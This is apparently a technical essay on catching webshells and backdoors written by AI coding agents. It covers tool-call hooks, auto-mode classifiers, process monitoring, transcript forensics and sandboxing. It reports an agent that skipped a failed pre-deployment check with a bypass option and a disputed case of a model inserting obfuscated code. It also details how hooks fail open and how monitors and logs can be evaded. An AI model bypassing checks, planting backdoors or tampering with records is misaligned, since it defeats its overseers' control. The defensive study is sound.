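A scanner that examines only a file has no information about who asked for it or where its text came from. Checking the tool call that writes the file can supply much of this context. Before anything is written to disk, the harness has the proposed content and path, and the transcript contains the user's request and most of what the agent has just read.

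Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a case where checking the agent's transcript might have helped. In June 2026 the company's software stopped Cursor from using a PowerShell script to put a file in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run at every login. The file's name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and couldn't confirm what it was for. If the agent had written the script, its transcript would probably have contained both the script and the request that led to it.

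The same information would help with the infected backup. A check on the tool call could consider that the owner had asked only for a restored site, and that the agent had just read an obfuscated script that used the same request field as the rewritten `cache-status.php`. That would be enough to hold the file for human review.

### Four checkpoints

| Checkpoint | What the check can use | What it can prevent | What it tends to miss |
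|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call runs | Proposed content, path, request, earlier reads | The write itself | Text that a command will download or generate |
| After the write | The finished file | Further use of the file | Requests that arrive before anyone removes it |
| At commit | All the changes in the commit | Release of the code | Uncommitted files and changes made on a live server |
| Later, in the log | The whole session | Repetition | Deleted records and text that the model never saw |

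Waiting until after the write is riskier on a live server than on a developer's laptop, where strangers can't usually reach the site.

A commit combines many small edits, so it is easier to scan than the individual edits. Git can run a check on the developer's machine before it accepts a commit, but a developer or an agent can skip that check with a command-line option. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed a pre-deployment check and retried with an option that skipped verification. A check on the server that hosts the repository is harder to avoid, as long as the agent's account can't change the server's rules.

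The log comes too late to prevent the first write, but defenders can use it to compare sessions. Once they find a malicious instruction file on one machine, they can search every stored transcript for its text and find the other agents that read it.

### How a hook inspects a write

A hook is a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point in a session. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one hook, PreToolUse, that runs after the model has produced a tool call and before the harness acts on it. A scanner could use it in four steps:

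1. The model produces a call to write `public/status.php`.
2. Claude Code sends the hook the tool's name, the file's full path and the proposed content.
3. The hook scans the content and can allow the call, deny it or ask the user.
4. If the hook denies the call, Claude Code does not write the file, and it tells the model why.

By default, Claude Code usually goes ahead with the write if the scanner crashes, times out or has a mistyped path in the settings. An exit code of 1, the conventional signal for failure, doesn't normally stop the call either. To block it, the hook has to exit with code 2 or return an explicit denial. Since version 2.1.295, the `onFailure` setting can make Claude Code block the call when the hook fails. A defender can test this by temporarily removing the scanner's script and checking that the next call is blocked.

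A hook can also fail because of the operating system. On Windows, the hook receives file paths with backslashes, so a rule that looks for `/public/` never matches and the write proceeds. A hook that inspects only Bash commands doesn't run when the agent uses PowerShell.

The larger gap is that a hook on the file-writing tools does not run when a shell command changes the same file. Claude Code's FileChanged hook runs when any program changes a watched file, but only after the change, so it can't prevent it. Claude Code can also list the files that a shell command changed in a Git repository, though Anthropic calls the list best effort and advises against using it to enforce a policy. The list omits files that Git ignores, and many projects have Git ignore their upload and cache folders, which are common places for webshells.

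Companies can install hooks through centrally managed settings. User and project settings can't override those hooks, so an agent can't switch them off by editing the project's settings.

### Classifiers that approve actions

Most people who use coding agents won't write their own scanner, so they rely on the vendor's checks. Asking the user about each action is a weak check, because people get used to approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In auto mode, a language model classifier decides whether to approve actions on the user's behalf.

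In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It screens each action with a quick yes-or-no pass, tuned to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that this pass flags. It doesn't read the agent's replies, so the agent can't use them to argue for its plan. It also doesn't read tool results, because these may contain planted instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore can't trace where the agent got something.

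A defender could separately check where a new file's code came from by using an ordinary program to test whether its lines also appear in an earlier tool result. Unlike a model, the program can't follow instructions planted in the text. This check would detect a copied webshell but probably miss one that the agent had thoroughly rewritten.

More importantly for webshells, the March design exempted writes and edits inside the project folder from the classifier, since the user could review them later in version control. The classifier would therefore not have checked an unsafe `public/status.php` if the agent created it with its file-writing tool, but would have checked the same file if the agent created it with a shell command. Anthropic's August announcement says auto mode sends each tool call through the classifier, so Anthropic may have since removed the exemption.

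An outside test suggests how many unauthorized actions the exemption let through. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority. The published error rates imply that 51 of the 115 actions it failed to block never reached the classifier, and most of those were probably edits to project files.

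| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, March: real sessions | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, March: synthetic data theft | 94.3% of 1,000 | not tested |
| BestHub: actions beyond the user's authority | 19% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 89% of 1,053 | not reported |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. Anthropic's test also included only 52 real actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. In the August study, paid testers were shown the same 1,053 commands and stopped only 13.6% of them. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the environment was set up for the study and they had nothing of their own to lose. But their attention also declined during the session. They stopped about 17% of commands early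 on and about 5% after 50 prompts, and real users face the same monotony.

None of these tests measured webshells, but Anthropic's default rules cover some related actions, such as adding login keys or scheduled jobs and running code from external repositories. A classifier that blocks 89% of obviously destructive commands could still approve a maintenance page that requires no login, because it looks like the work the user requested.

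Meta's CodeShield, part of the open-source LlamaFirewall safeguards for agents, runs static analysis on model-generated code to find insecure patterns. Because it checks code rather than actions, it is better suited to catching webshells written by accident, but the code alone doesn't show whether the file is going to a public folder or a set of test samples.

### Rebuilding the file before the scan

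Harnesses usually send and store tool calls as JSON, a text format that marks quotation marks and line breaks with backslashes:

```
in the message:   "value = \"a\"\nrun value"
in the file:      value = "a"
                  run value
```

A byte pattern written for a file may not match the JSON message that contains the file's text. Some programs store the angle bracket that opens a block of PHP as `\u003c`, which hides the marker that many rules look for. The scanner should read the message with a JSON parser and scan the resulting text. A shell command that contains a script may need another round of decoding, because the shell has its own quoting rules. Decoding too many times can remove backslashes that belong to the script.

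Edits need more work because the call contains only the old and new text. One small edit can turn a harmless script into a webshell:

```
before:   value = a fixed command
          run value

edit:     replace "a fixed command" with "a field of the request"

after:    value = a field of the request
          run value
```

When the new text in an edit contains an input channel but no execution sink, a rule that requires both will not fire on the edit alone. A scanner that runs before the call can read the current file, apply the edit in memory and examine the result. One that works from the log has to start with a known version of the file and apply each edit in order, skipping any that failed or that the user refused. Code formatters and people also change files between the agent's edits, so the scanner should compare its reconstruction with the file on disk whenever it can.

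An agent may split a webshell between two files that are harmless until someone combines them. Claude Code's PostToolBatch hook helps a little because it receives a whole group of parallel tool calls together, but the two writes may be an hour apart and therefore in different groups. A later command can also turn a text file in a notes folder into a live script by renaming it and moving it to the web folder, even though the command contains none of the file's text. A change to the server's settings can have the same effect on every file in a folder.

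Shell commands can create files by redirecting output, copying, unpacking an archive, downloading, or running another program. If the command contains the file's text, the scanner can extract it. Otherwise, the scanner should identify the file's likely destination and examine the file after the command runs.

Tools on other machines may leave even less to inspect. In *Commanding attention*, Griggs set up an MCP tool that wrote a file on a separate computer. The computer running Claude Code recorded only an outgoing connection. The tool's only input was a filename, so the call would not have contained the file's content either. A defender who doesn't control the other computer would have to decide whether to allow the call from the tool's name and description.

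### Live shells and quoted text

Scanners can also flag webshell code that no server will run, whether it is in a security report, a detection rule or a transcript.

In 2025 a user reported that ClamAV had flagged a JSON file of security research, supplied with a Splunk add-on, as a Unix trojan. The alarms began with the first scan after the user installed the add-on. That timing is consistent with a false alarm, since research about malware often includes text from it, but it doesn't prove that the file was safe.

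Whether code in a file can run depends on how a program opens the file. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a bug report about Codex on Windows. A user had asked Codex to inspect some old transcripts. Codex wrote a Bash command with a transcript's path where Bash expects a program, so Bash tried to execute the transcript. The transcript included Codex's built-in safety instructions, which contained a destructive command, presumably as an example of what to avoid. Bash ran that command and deleted the user's home directory.

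A JSON report that quotes a PHP webshell could itself become a webshell if the server processed the report as PHP, as can happen with a polyglot image. The backslashes that JSON adds before double quotation marks would often break the quoted code, but code without those marks could still run. Keeping reports and transcripts out of the folders that a server publishes avoids the problem.

A scanner should therefore check four things before it treats shell code as quoted:

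- whether the file is in a folder that a server publishes;
- whether the server's settings would run a file of that type there;
- whether another script loads it;
- whether a command in the session runs, moves or renames it.

If the scanner can't establish these, it should treat the code as live.

It is safer to scan transcripts without automatically deleting them, check that they have the expected format, and raise an alarm if any program tries to execute one. If the transcript folder were excluded from scanning, an intruder could hide malware there. Automatic deletion would destroy evidence, possibly during an investigation.

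Most of the alarms users have reported on agent software concern programs. In *Windows Defender flags Codex computer-use helper as Trojan:Win32/ClickFix.DE!MTB*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user found the alarm on two computers, and a second user had the same problem with an identical file. The program appeared to have no digital signature. The second user also reported that Windows had flagged Codex's settings file, `config.toml`, as a threat. *Agent update blocked by Windows Defender (Trojan:Win32/ClickFix.R!ml)* reports a similar block on Cursor's agent, whose updater downloaded a script and immediately ran it. In *False Positive*, a user of Google's Antigravity writes that the security product SentinelOne classified Antigravity as ransomware.

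None of these user reports confirms that the alarm was false. In *Security Software False Positives*, a Microsoft Defender employee writing in a personal capacity urges extreme care before concluding that an alarm is wrong. The tampered Claude Code extension supports this advice because it also looked like genuine agent software. The two users in the Codex thread who discussed what to do decided to keep the program blocked until Microsoft or OpenAI confirmed it was authentic.

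### Deciding what to do with a write

The table below shows how facts other than a file's content can change the response.

| Content | Destination | Will a server run it? | Request | Origin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request field reaches a sink | Public web folder | Yes | Restore a site | Rewritten from a backup | Block, keep both versions and look for an earlier break-in |
| Request field reaches a sink | Public web folder | Yes | Build a maintenance page | Composed by the model | Hold until someone adds a login and limits the commands |
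| Request field reaches a sink | A client's live server | Yes | Install a shell for a security test | Composed or copied | Block unless the server's owner has confirmed the test |
| Request field reaches a sink | Sample folder | No | Make scanner samples | Composed or copied | Allow, and watch for moves |
| Webshell code in a report | Analysis folder | No | Explain a suspicious file | Quoted | Allow without an alarm |
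| Setting that makes uploads run as scripts | Server settings | Other files will run | Fix image uploads | Any | Hold, and scan the upload folder |
| Command that downloads a plugin | Public web folder | Yes | Add a feature | Never read by the model | Run it on an isolated copy, then scan the result |

Reviewers should give the user's request less weight than the destination. The request helps distinguish an accident from an attack, but it can be false, and the maintenance page in the second row gives strangers the same access whether or not the user asked for it.

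The table is an untested starting point for writing rules. Some facts will often be missing. For example, an agent may have read the source of its code in a different session, or the project may not show which folders the live server publishes. A rule that treated every unknown as dangerous would delay a lot of ordinary work.

### The base rate among 200,000 writes

Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 file writes in a month, and five of them are malicious. A detector with 98% recall would catch 4.9 of the five on average. Its usefulness then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

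| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious writes caught | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 20 |
| Precision | 0.24% | 20% |

At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 167 hours to check the alarms in the first column and about two hours for those in the second.

Detection looks easier in research datasets because they contain a much higher share of webshells. Webshells made up 18.5% of the files in the collection used in the BFAD tests, compared with 0.0025% of the writes here. On that collection, a detector with 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 96%.

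Testers need a large sample to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. If the detector checked 30,000 harmless writes without a false alarm, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.01%. The sample would also have to resemble the company's own writes, including its administration tools and security reports.

Raising alarms only for writes to certain destinations can reduce the number of alarms without a better detector. If 4,000 of the 200,000 writes go to places where a server runs scripts, and four of the five malicious writes are among them, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 40 false alarms and catch 3.9 malicious writes on average. Its precision would rise from 0.24% to about 9%. However, it would ignore the fifth malicious write, which could become dangerous if someone later moved the file.

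Mistakes are less of a problem when a tool blocks actions automatically than when it sends alarms to an analyst. At auto mode's reported false positive rate of 0.4%, 200,000 harmless actions would produce 800 mistaken blocks. Anthropic argues that each of these usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. An agent following planted instructions can also look for another way, so Claude Code stops and asks the user after three consecutive blocks or 20 in one session.

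### Transcripts as evidence

*When the Model Turns Hostile* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a disputed incident from May 2026, in which GPT-5.3-Codex read a file called `adminRoutes.js` during a session and wrote it back with obfuscated code added. The same code was in configuration files in other projects. Only one session log contained the code, which Vaughan takes as confirmation that the model was the sole source.

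The log doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Malware on the developer's machine could have inserted the code in all of these files, and the agent could then have copied it while rewriting `adminRoutes.js`. This possibility is worth ruling out because the code appears in several projects. An investigator would need to know whether the code was in the result of the agent's read or only in its later write. Even if the code was missing from the result, it could still have been in the file, because the agent used `sed`, which can print selected lines, and may have seen only part of the file. Version history and a malware scan of the machine would be better evidence than the number of logs that contain the code.

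A transcript may also be incomplete. Claude Code stores the work of subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates tasks, in separate files. It also saves very long command output to a separate file, leaving only a short preview in the transcript. When the agent stops, the main transcript may not yet include its final reply. An investigator should therefore copy the whole session folder soon, because Claude Code deletes sessions after 30 days by default.

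Griggs says another Claude Code file, `.claude/history.jsonl`, is a useful source of prompts. Its entries record the user's words, the time and the project, which could help an investigator find the right session. But a company that collected only this file would have the request for a webshell and not the tool call that wrote it.

Hooks can make the record differ from what happened or from what the user saw. One kind can change a tool call before it runs, so the content on disk may differ from what the model wrote. Another can replace a tool's result before the model reads it. A third changes only the text on screen, so a user may honestly remember a reply that isn't in the transcript, which keeps the original. An investigator should save the hook settings along with the session.

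The user's own account can usually change or delete these transcript files, and so can any malware or agent running under it. ClawHub's *Codex Sessions Manager* (2026) describes an ordinary tool that lets an agent list, export, delete and restore Codex sessions. A missing transcript is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up, and a transcript that looks intact may still have been edited.

Sending a copy of each tool call to another machine as it happens makes later tampering much harder. Claude Code's hooks can post the details of each call to a web address, and the copies can be stored where the developer's account can't change them. If the receiving server is down, the call goes ahead without being copied unless the defender has configured Claude Code to block it.

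Collecting transcripts centrally also creates a store of secrets. SpecterOps notes that sessions may contain sensitive material, including internal addresses, deployment procedures and commands with credentials. Anthropic warns that a password in a blocked prompt can still be saved to disk in the transcript and the prompt history. The transcripts stolen from Cursor show what an intruder can do with even a few exposed credentials.

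For routine detection, a company could log the path, time, tool name and hash of each file an agent writes, and keep the full text for a shorter period under tighter access. After the text is deleted, an investigator could still use the hash to find which session wrote a known webshell, as long as the file had not changed since. The hash would not be enough to read the code or find a slightly different copy, so the company has to decide how long to keep the full text before it knows which sessions it will need.

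## Detecting a backdoor by what it does on the machine

Some backdoor code never appears in full in a file or transcript. In the 0DIN demonstration, the harmful command came from an outside server only when the setup script ran. The cookie-controlled webshells that Microsoft (2026) described build part of their code only after the right request arrives, and a memory-only webshell has no file. Packages can also fetch malicious code when they are built. In June 2026 attackers tampered with more than 1,500 packages in the Arch User Repository, a collection of Linux software, as Wake reports in *Investigating AI Tools and Modern Linux Intrusions*. The applications were clean, but their build scripts pulled in other packages that installed the malware.

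To be useful to an intruder, a backdoor must eventually act, for example by starting a program, reading data or opening a connection. Monitoring software can often record that action however well the code is disguised. But while a backdoor is idle there is nothing to record, so file scanning is still necessary.

### Programs that a web server starts

Process lineage is especially informative on a web server, which normally starts few kinds of program. The following chain would be suspicious on most sites, because `whoami` prints the name of the current account and intruders often run it first:

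```
web server -> PHP -> command shell -> whoami
```

The NSA lists a dozen Linux commands that intruders often use but web applications rarely start, including `whoami`, `hostname` and `crontab`. Its sample settings for Linux's audit system record every program that runs under the web server's account, even if the program that started it has already exited.

Elastic's *Suspicious Command Execution via Web Server* (2026), a detection rule from a company that sells security monitoring, raises an alarm if a new process meets four conditions:

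1. Its parent is a web server or a program that runs web applications.
2. The process is a command shell with a command to carry out.
3. The command contains something suspicious, such as a decoding step, a password file or a reverse shell.
4. The command is not on a list of known harmless ones.

Elastic tags this rule as noisy because ordinary web applications also start shells. Its exclusions cover shells started to check the PHP version, back up a database into an upload folder, convert video and edit scheduled jobs. Splunk's *Windows Suspicious Child Process Spawned From WebServer* has the same problem with vendors' applications, and Splunk advises defenders to learn what is normal on their servers before they turn the rule on. Exclusions reduce the noise, but a malicious command that resembles an excluded one raises no alarm.

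An unsafe maintenance page written by an agent is harder to detect from process lineage. If the page restarts a stuck job through a command shell, normal use and abuse produce the same lineage. They differ in the command and in who sent the request, so an analyst has to match the time of the process with the access log.

Process lineage also misses a webshell that runs entirely within PHP, because no new program starts. It can lead to the wrong parent too, as in Microsoft's case, where the command that restored the deleted webshell had cron as its parent instead of the web server.

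Microsoft provides a sample search for jobs that run every minute, though it seems unlikely to find them. The search counts how often the same command runs within each minute and reports counts above ten, but a job that runs once a minute would normally have a count of one. Counting over an hour would work better, although it would also return harmless results, because many web applications have a scheduler that runs every minute.

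### New and changed files

Comparing files with a known-good copy can miss a webshell if the software compares only file hashes. NSA's sample script for Windows works this way, so it doesn't report a file that someone has moved or renamed without changing its contents. The script could therefore miss a webshell sample moved from a notes folder to a place where the server runs it. NSA's Linux command compares files by path and would report the move.

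The comparison should include the server's settings, since these determine which files run as scripts. It can't find code that exists only in memory, and code that an application stores in its database needs a separate check.

Comparing a server's files with a reference copy also turns up legitimate differences from updates, caches and customers' uploads. A company whose agents release code several times a day would have a long list to review, but updating the reference copy with each release could add a webshell to it. A better reference includes only changes that someone has reviewed, so the comparison reports any file on the server that did not come from one.

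File-integrity monitoring checks files continuously instead of once a night, so it can catch a script that an intruder deletes after an hour. Some products can also block the change. In NSA's example, an internal application handles only PDF files, and the monitoring software can reject every upload with another extension.

### Access logs and outgoing connections

Besides its log search for rarely visited addresses, NSA supplies scripts that rank all addresses by number of distinct visitors and print the lowest 5%. On a site with 2,000 addresses, such a script prints at least 100 even if there is no webshell, so its output is only a list of places to look first. Checking which of those addresses are new and which don't belong to any release would shorten the list considerably.

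Searching for rarely requested addresses may miss a webshell that an intruder has added to a popular page. The cookie-controlled webshells, for example, could be in a site's `index.php`, which every visitor requests. Both NSA tools also skip requests that the server answered with an error, although some webshells return a fake "page not found" message. A defender can repeat the search on the error replies. The usual harmless results are administration pages, old links and monitoring services.

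An intruder often needs the web server to open outgoing connections later, to download more tools or reach an internal database, even if the webshell itself never opens one. The NSA suggests looking for connections from a public web server to internal machines it has no reason to contact. This can work well on a well-documented network, but payment services, plugin updates and backups also cause connections, and a new feature can suddenly add a legitimate destination.

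The traffic's destination may not reveal much either. Akamai, a web delivery and security company, found malware that blended its communications into requests to a language model's API. On a machine where a coding agent sends such requests all day, a rule based only on the type of traffic would probably miss it.

### Monitoring inside the language runtime

The runtime is the software that executes a script, such as the PHP interpreter or the Java virtual machine. A monitor inside it can inspect each call to an execution sink just before the call happens. By then the script has decoded its text and assembled any hidden function names, so the disguise no longer helps:

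```
in the file:      build a function name from fragments
                  call that function with decoded text

at the monitor:   a page is about to run a system command
                  the command came from a cookie
```

The monitor can also detect PHP code that runs inside the existing process, which process lineage misses, and record which request caused the call. In Java, it can report a new handler in the server's in-memory list.

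Legitimate programs also run generated code. Template systems turn page designs into PHP, and administration consoles run code that staff type in. A rule that blocks every such call would break these programs. A rule that only checks whether request data reaches the call has trouble, as a data-flow tracer does, when the program has already made that data safe.

A simpler PHP setting can turn off the functions that run system commands, but a webshell could still read files and passwords because the setting can't turn off the language construct that runs text as PHP code.

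Code below the runtime can escape this kind of monitor. *A Toolkit for Runtime Detection of Userspace Implants* (2019) describes a 2013 intrusion in which attackers compromised many Linux servers at a large European IT company. They put an implant into running processes by changing the table through which a program finds its library functions. Nobody detected it until the intruders revealed themselves by mistake. The case is old and did not involve a webshell, but it shows that an implant can run in a process for some time without any file to scan.

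### Coding agents on a developer's machine

Rules based on what a program normally does are much weaker on a developer's machine, because a coding agent starts shells, writes scripts and opens connections as part of its work. Griggs, writing for the security company Red Canary, tested what monitoring software records when Claude Code creates a file by three different methods:

| How Claude Code created the file | What its own machine recorded |
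|---|---|
| Built-in tool | Claude Code's process created the file, with no shell in between |
| MCP tool on the same machine | Claude Code started a helper, which started Python, which created the file |
| MCP tool on another machine | Claude Code opened an outgoing connection |

A rule that matches files written by Claude Code's own process would catch only the first. Following the chain of parent processes would also catch the second, but catching the third requires monitoring on the other machine. Griggs concludes that existing methods still work on agents, but that the same prompt can lead to very different process chains depending on which tools the user has installed. The records included the file's name but not its content or the user's request, so an analyst could not have used them to tell a webshell from a harmless script in the same folder.

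### Tunnels under a Claude Code session

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac on which Claude Code's activity looked much like an intrusion. Shells running under Claude Code tried a public web address until it responded, sent it a username and password, and fetched a summary of spending. The session also started a tunnel, a program that connects outward to a relay service and gives a web application on the Mac a public address. It then installed startup entries to keep the application and its tunnels running, and a watchdog that checked the public address every minute.

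The activity could have been malicious, but the same steps would also make sense for a developer who wanted to use a private dashboard from elsewhere and asked the agent to keep it online. It looked suspicious because the password was readable in the command, the repeated attempts resembled malware contacting its controller, and someone had started Claude Code with an option that skips permission prompts. The Cyrillic status messages don't help distinguish between these explanations, since many developers write Russian.

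Elastic did not resolve the question and does not mention asking the developer or reading the session's transcript, either of which might have answered it.

The alarm was useful even if the developer had approved everything, because a tunnel lets strangers reach a page on the laptop. If an agent had written a maintenance page without a login, anyone who found the address could have run commands on the laptop.

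Four rules each detected only part of the sequence. One fired on the startup entries, two on the network connections, and one on a search for running processes. A fifth rule fires whenever an AI tool starts another program, which includes routine version-control commands and Claude Code reading its own login token. Elastic recommends using that rule only for context, and keeping the alerts on tunnels and startup entries active even when the parent process is a trusted agent. This seems right, since a trusted agent following a planted instruction would also be the parent process. In a separate case, Elastic reports that its software blocked a Cursor session from extracting decrypted passwords from a Mac's Keychain.

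### When rules mistake an agent for an intruder

Claude Code sometimes checks which versions of Python a Windows machine has by running a PowerShell command that searches for the wildcard pattern `python*`. *FP*, a user's report on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes how this harmless search set off a high-priority alarm. The rule was meant to detect intruders who use wildcards to disguise the name of a PowerShell command, but it didn't distinguish this from the documented use of wildcards to find programs, which is what Claude Code was doing.

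The user stopped the alarms with an exception for any command containing a temporary file name that Claude Code adds to its PowerShell commands. They called this "zero-risk" in their environment, which is too optimistic. The exception covers everything Claude Code runs through PowerShell that would trigger this rule, including a disguised command from a planted instruction file. It would also cover any other program that included the same text in its commands. An exception limited to this search, with Claude Code as the parent process, would remove the false alarm and leave the rule active for the agent's other commands.

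Such mistakes take up more time when an agent and an intruder are on the same machine. Huntress' *Codex Red* reports that in March 2026, a developer told Codex that their Linux computer's fans were very loud, and Codex suggested slowing the processor. The developer was satisfied because the noise stopped, but the cryptocurrency miner that had caused it was still running.

Later the developer installed monitoring software from Huntress, a security company, and it began raising alarms. At least two groups of intruders were active on the machine. At the same time, Codex was running commands to build the developer's applications and look for suspicious activity. One flagged command only checked whether a local web application was responding. But it packed several operations into one line and discarded error messages, as intruders' commands often do, and an intruder could have used it to find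 services on the machine. Huntress's analysts had to compare the commands' times with Codex's session logs and chat history to work out which ones the developer had caused.

Codex removed one miner and some scheduled jobs, but the intruders set up eight ways to restart their malware. Codex had no administrator rights, so it probably couldn't inspect all the places they used. The intruders also copied login keys and cloud credentials. When they returned on 6 April, they deleted more than 40 log files, and the analysts had to rely mainly on what Huntress's software had already recorded.

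The machine's owner rebuilt it, but the same intruders infected it again on 16 April. Huntress believes they got in through a known flaw in the web framework of an application the developer had built with AI. The flaw was in the framework, so this isn't a case of a model writing a backdoor.

Huntress, which sells the services of human analysts, presents the incident as evidence that AI can't replace them. The first diagnosis supports this, because Codex treated the noise and missed the miner. The reinfection is weaker support, because Huntress had been monitoring the machine for about four weeks by then and identified the intruders' likely way in only after they had used it again.

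### Following an agent's actions through files

Suppose an agent writes a script and a cron job, then exits. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a reverse shell. Process lineage traces the shell back to cron but not to the agent, because the agent started neither of them. Only the files the agent wrote connect it to the shell.

Two research systems record that connection by attaching labels to processes and files inside the Linux kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, start by marking the agent's process, then pass the mark on with simple rules. If a mark is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the main rules for files are

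file's mark after a write = file's mark OR process's mark,

process's mark after a read = process's mark OR file's mark.

A child process inherits its parent's mark, and a parent receives the mark of a child that exits. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate monitoring script later read it through a helper program. Agent-Warden connected the two scripts in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two versions of the software. Langfuse, a tool that records activity inside AI applications, did not show the later steps. Every run used the same prepared sequence, so the results show that the rules work as designed, but not how often the system would connect unrelated events.

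*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each of the agent's exchanges with the model its own label. The system reads each exchange before encryption or after decryption, so an investigator can trace a later action back to the prompt that led to it. In one case, it traced a reverse shell that cron started back to the prompt behind it. In another, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md and a later session followed it, and the label on the file connected the two sessions. The system slowed three ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

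Neither study tested a webshell, but the method could help detect one. If an agent wrote `status.php` directly on a server, PHP would pick up the file's label when it read the page, and the commands that the page started would inherit it. The label would not follow the file through Git to another server, because it exists only in the first machine's kernel. Cui and colleagues also note that their file labels disappear when the machine restarts, but a cron job survives.

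Labels can also spread too far. If a web server process reads one harmless page written by an agent, the process is labeled, and so is every log and cache file it then writes. Programs that read those files are labeled in turn, until the labels are little help in tracing what caused an event. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and letting users set expiry times, but they have not measured how many links are false or missing.

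Both systems also depend on an uncompromised kernel. In the Arch attack, the malware installed a rootkit wherever it gained administrator rights, which hid its activity at the kernel level. Records already copied to another machine would survive, but later ones may be incomplete.

### Limiting the harm when detection fails

Some settings can stop a backdoor from working even if nobody notices it:

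| Measure | Route it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No script execution in upload folders | A stranger uploads a webshell and requests it | An upload that another script loads as code |
| Read-only web root | The web application saves a new script among the site's pages | A script in a normal release, or a memory-only webshell |
| Sandboxed agent | Planted instructions make the agent change login keys, startup settings or other projects | Unsafe code in the project itself |
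| Restricted outgoing traffic | A script fetches its payload, or opens a reverse shell or tunnel | A webshell that answers incoming requests, or traffic through a permitted service |
| Separate build and deployment credentials | A malicious package or misled agent uses the build job's access to change the live server | Malicious code in a release that someone approves |

The web server must be configured to treat everything in an upload folder as plain data. Removing a file's execute permission stops Linux from running it as a program, but PHP can still run any script it can read.

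The web root is the folder that holds the site's published files. Making it read-only works best if the web application's account doesn't own those files, because an owner can usually restore its own write permission. Sites that install their own updates need another arrangement, such as a separate account that can write only during an update. The NSA recommends file-integrity monitoring for applications that can't run with a read-only web root.

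The main choice in sandboxing an agent is which files and connections to allow. *ClawLess* (2026), a proposed security model for agents, assumes that an agent will eventually become malicious because it reads so much untrusted material. No measured rate supports that assumption, but it is a sensible basis for choosing permissions because the user can't know in advance which file will contain a planted instruction. A sandbox would have kept the AGENTS.md file in Downloads from changing Codex's settings for the whole computer, provided the agent couldn't write to the folders containing those settings. It wouldn't have stopped an agent from repairing `cache-status.php`, because that file was part of the job.

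The services a sandbox can reach need as much protection as the sandbox. OpenAI's test agents, for example, took over their internal package store. For the same reason, a list of permitted destinations should be short and cover DNS lookups, which can also carry data. On a server, blocking unneeded connections to internal machines limits how far an intruder can get with a working webshell.

Building software often means running other people's code, so it helps to give the build and deployment jobs separate credentials. The build job can download packages and produce a release, but it has no key to the live server. A second job holds that key and copies the finished release without running any of the project's scripts. In the Arch attack, the malicious code ran during the build, so with this setup it would have had no deployment key to steal. The same separation would help with agents that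 read bug reports from strangers, like the one at Cline.
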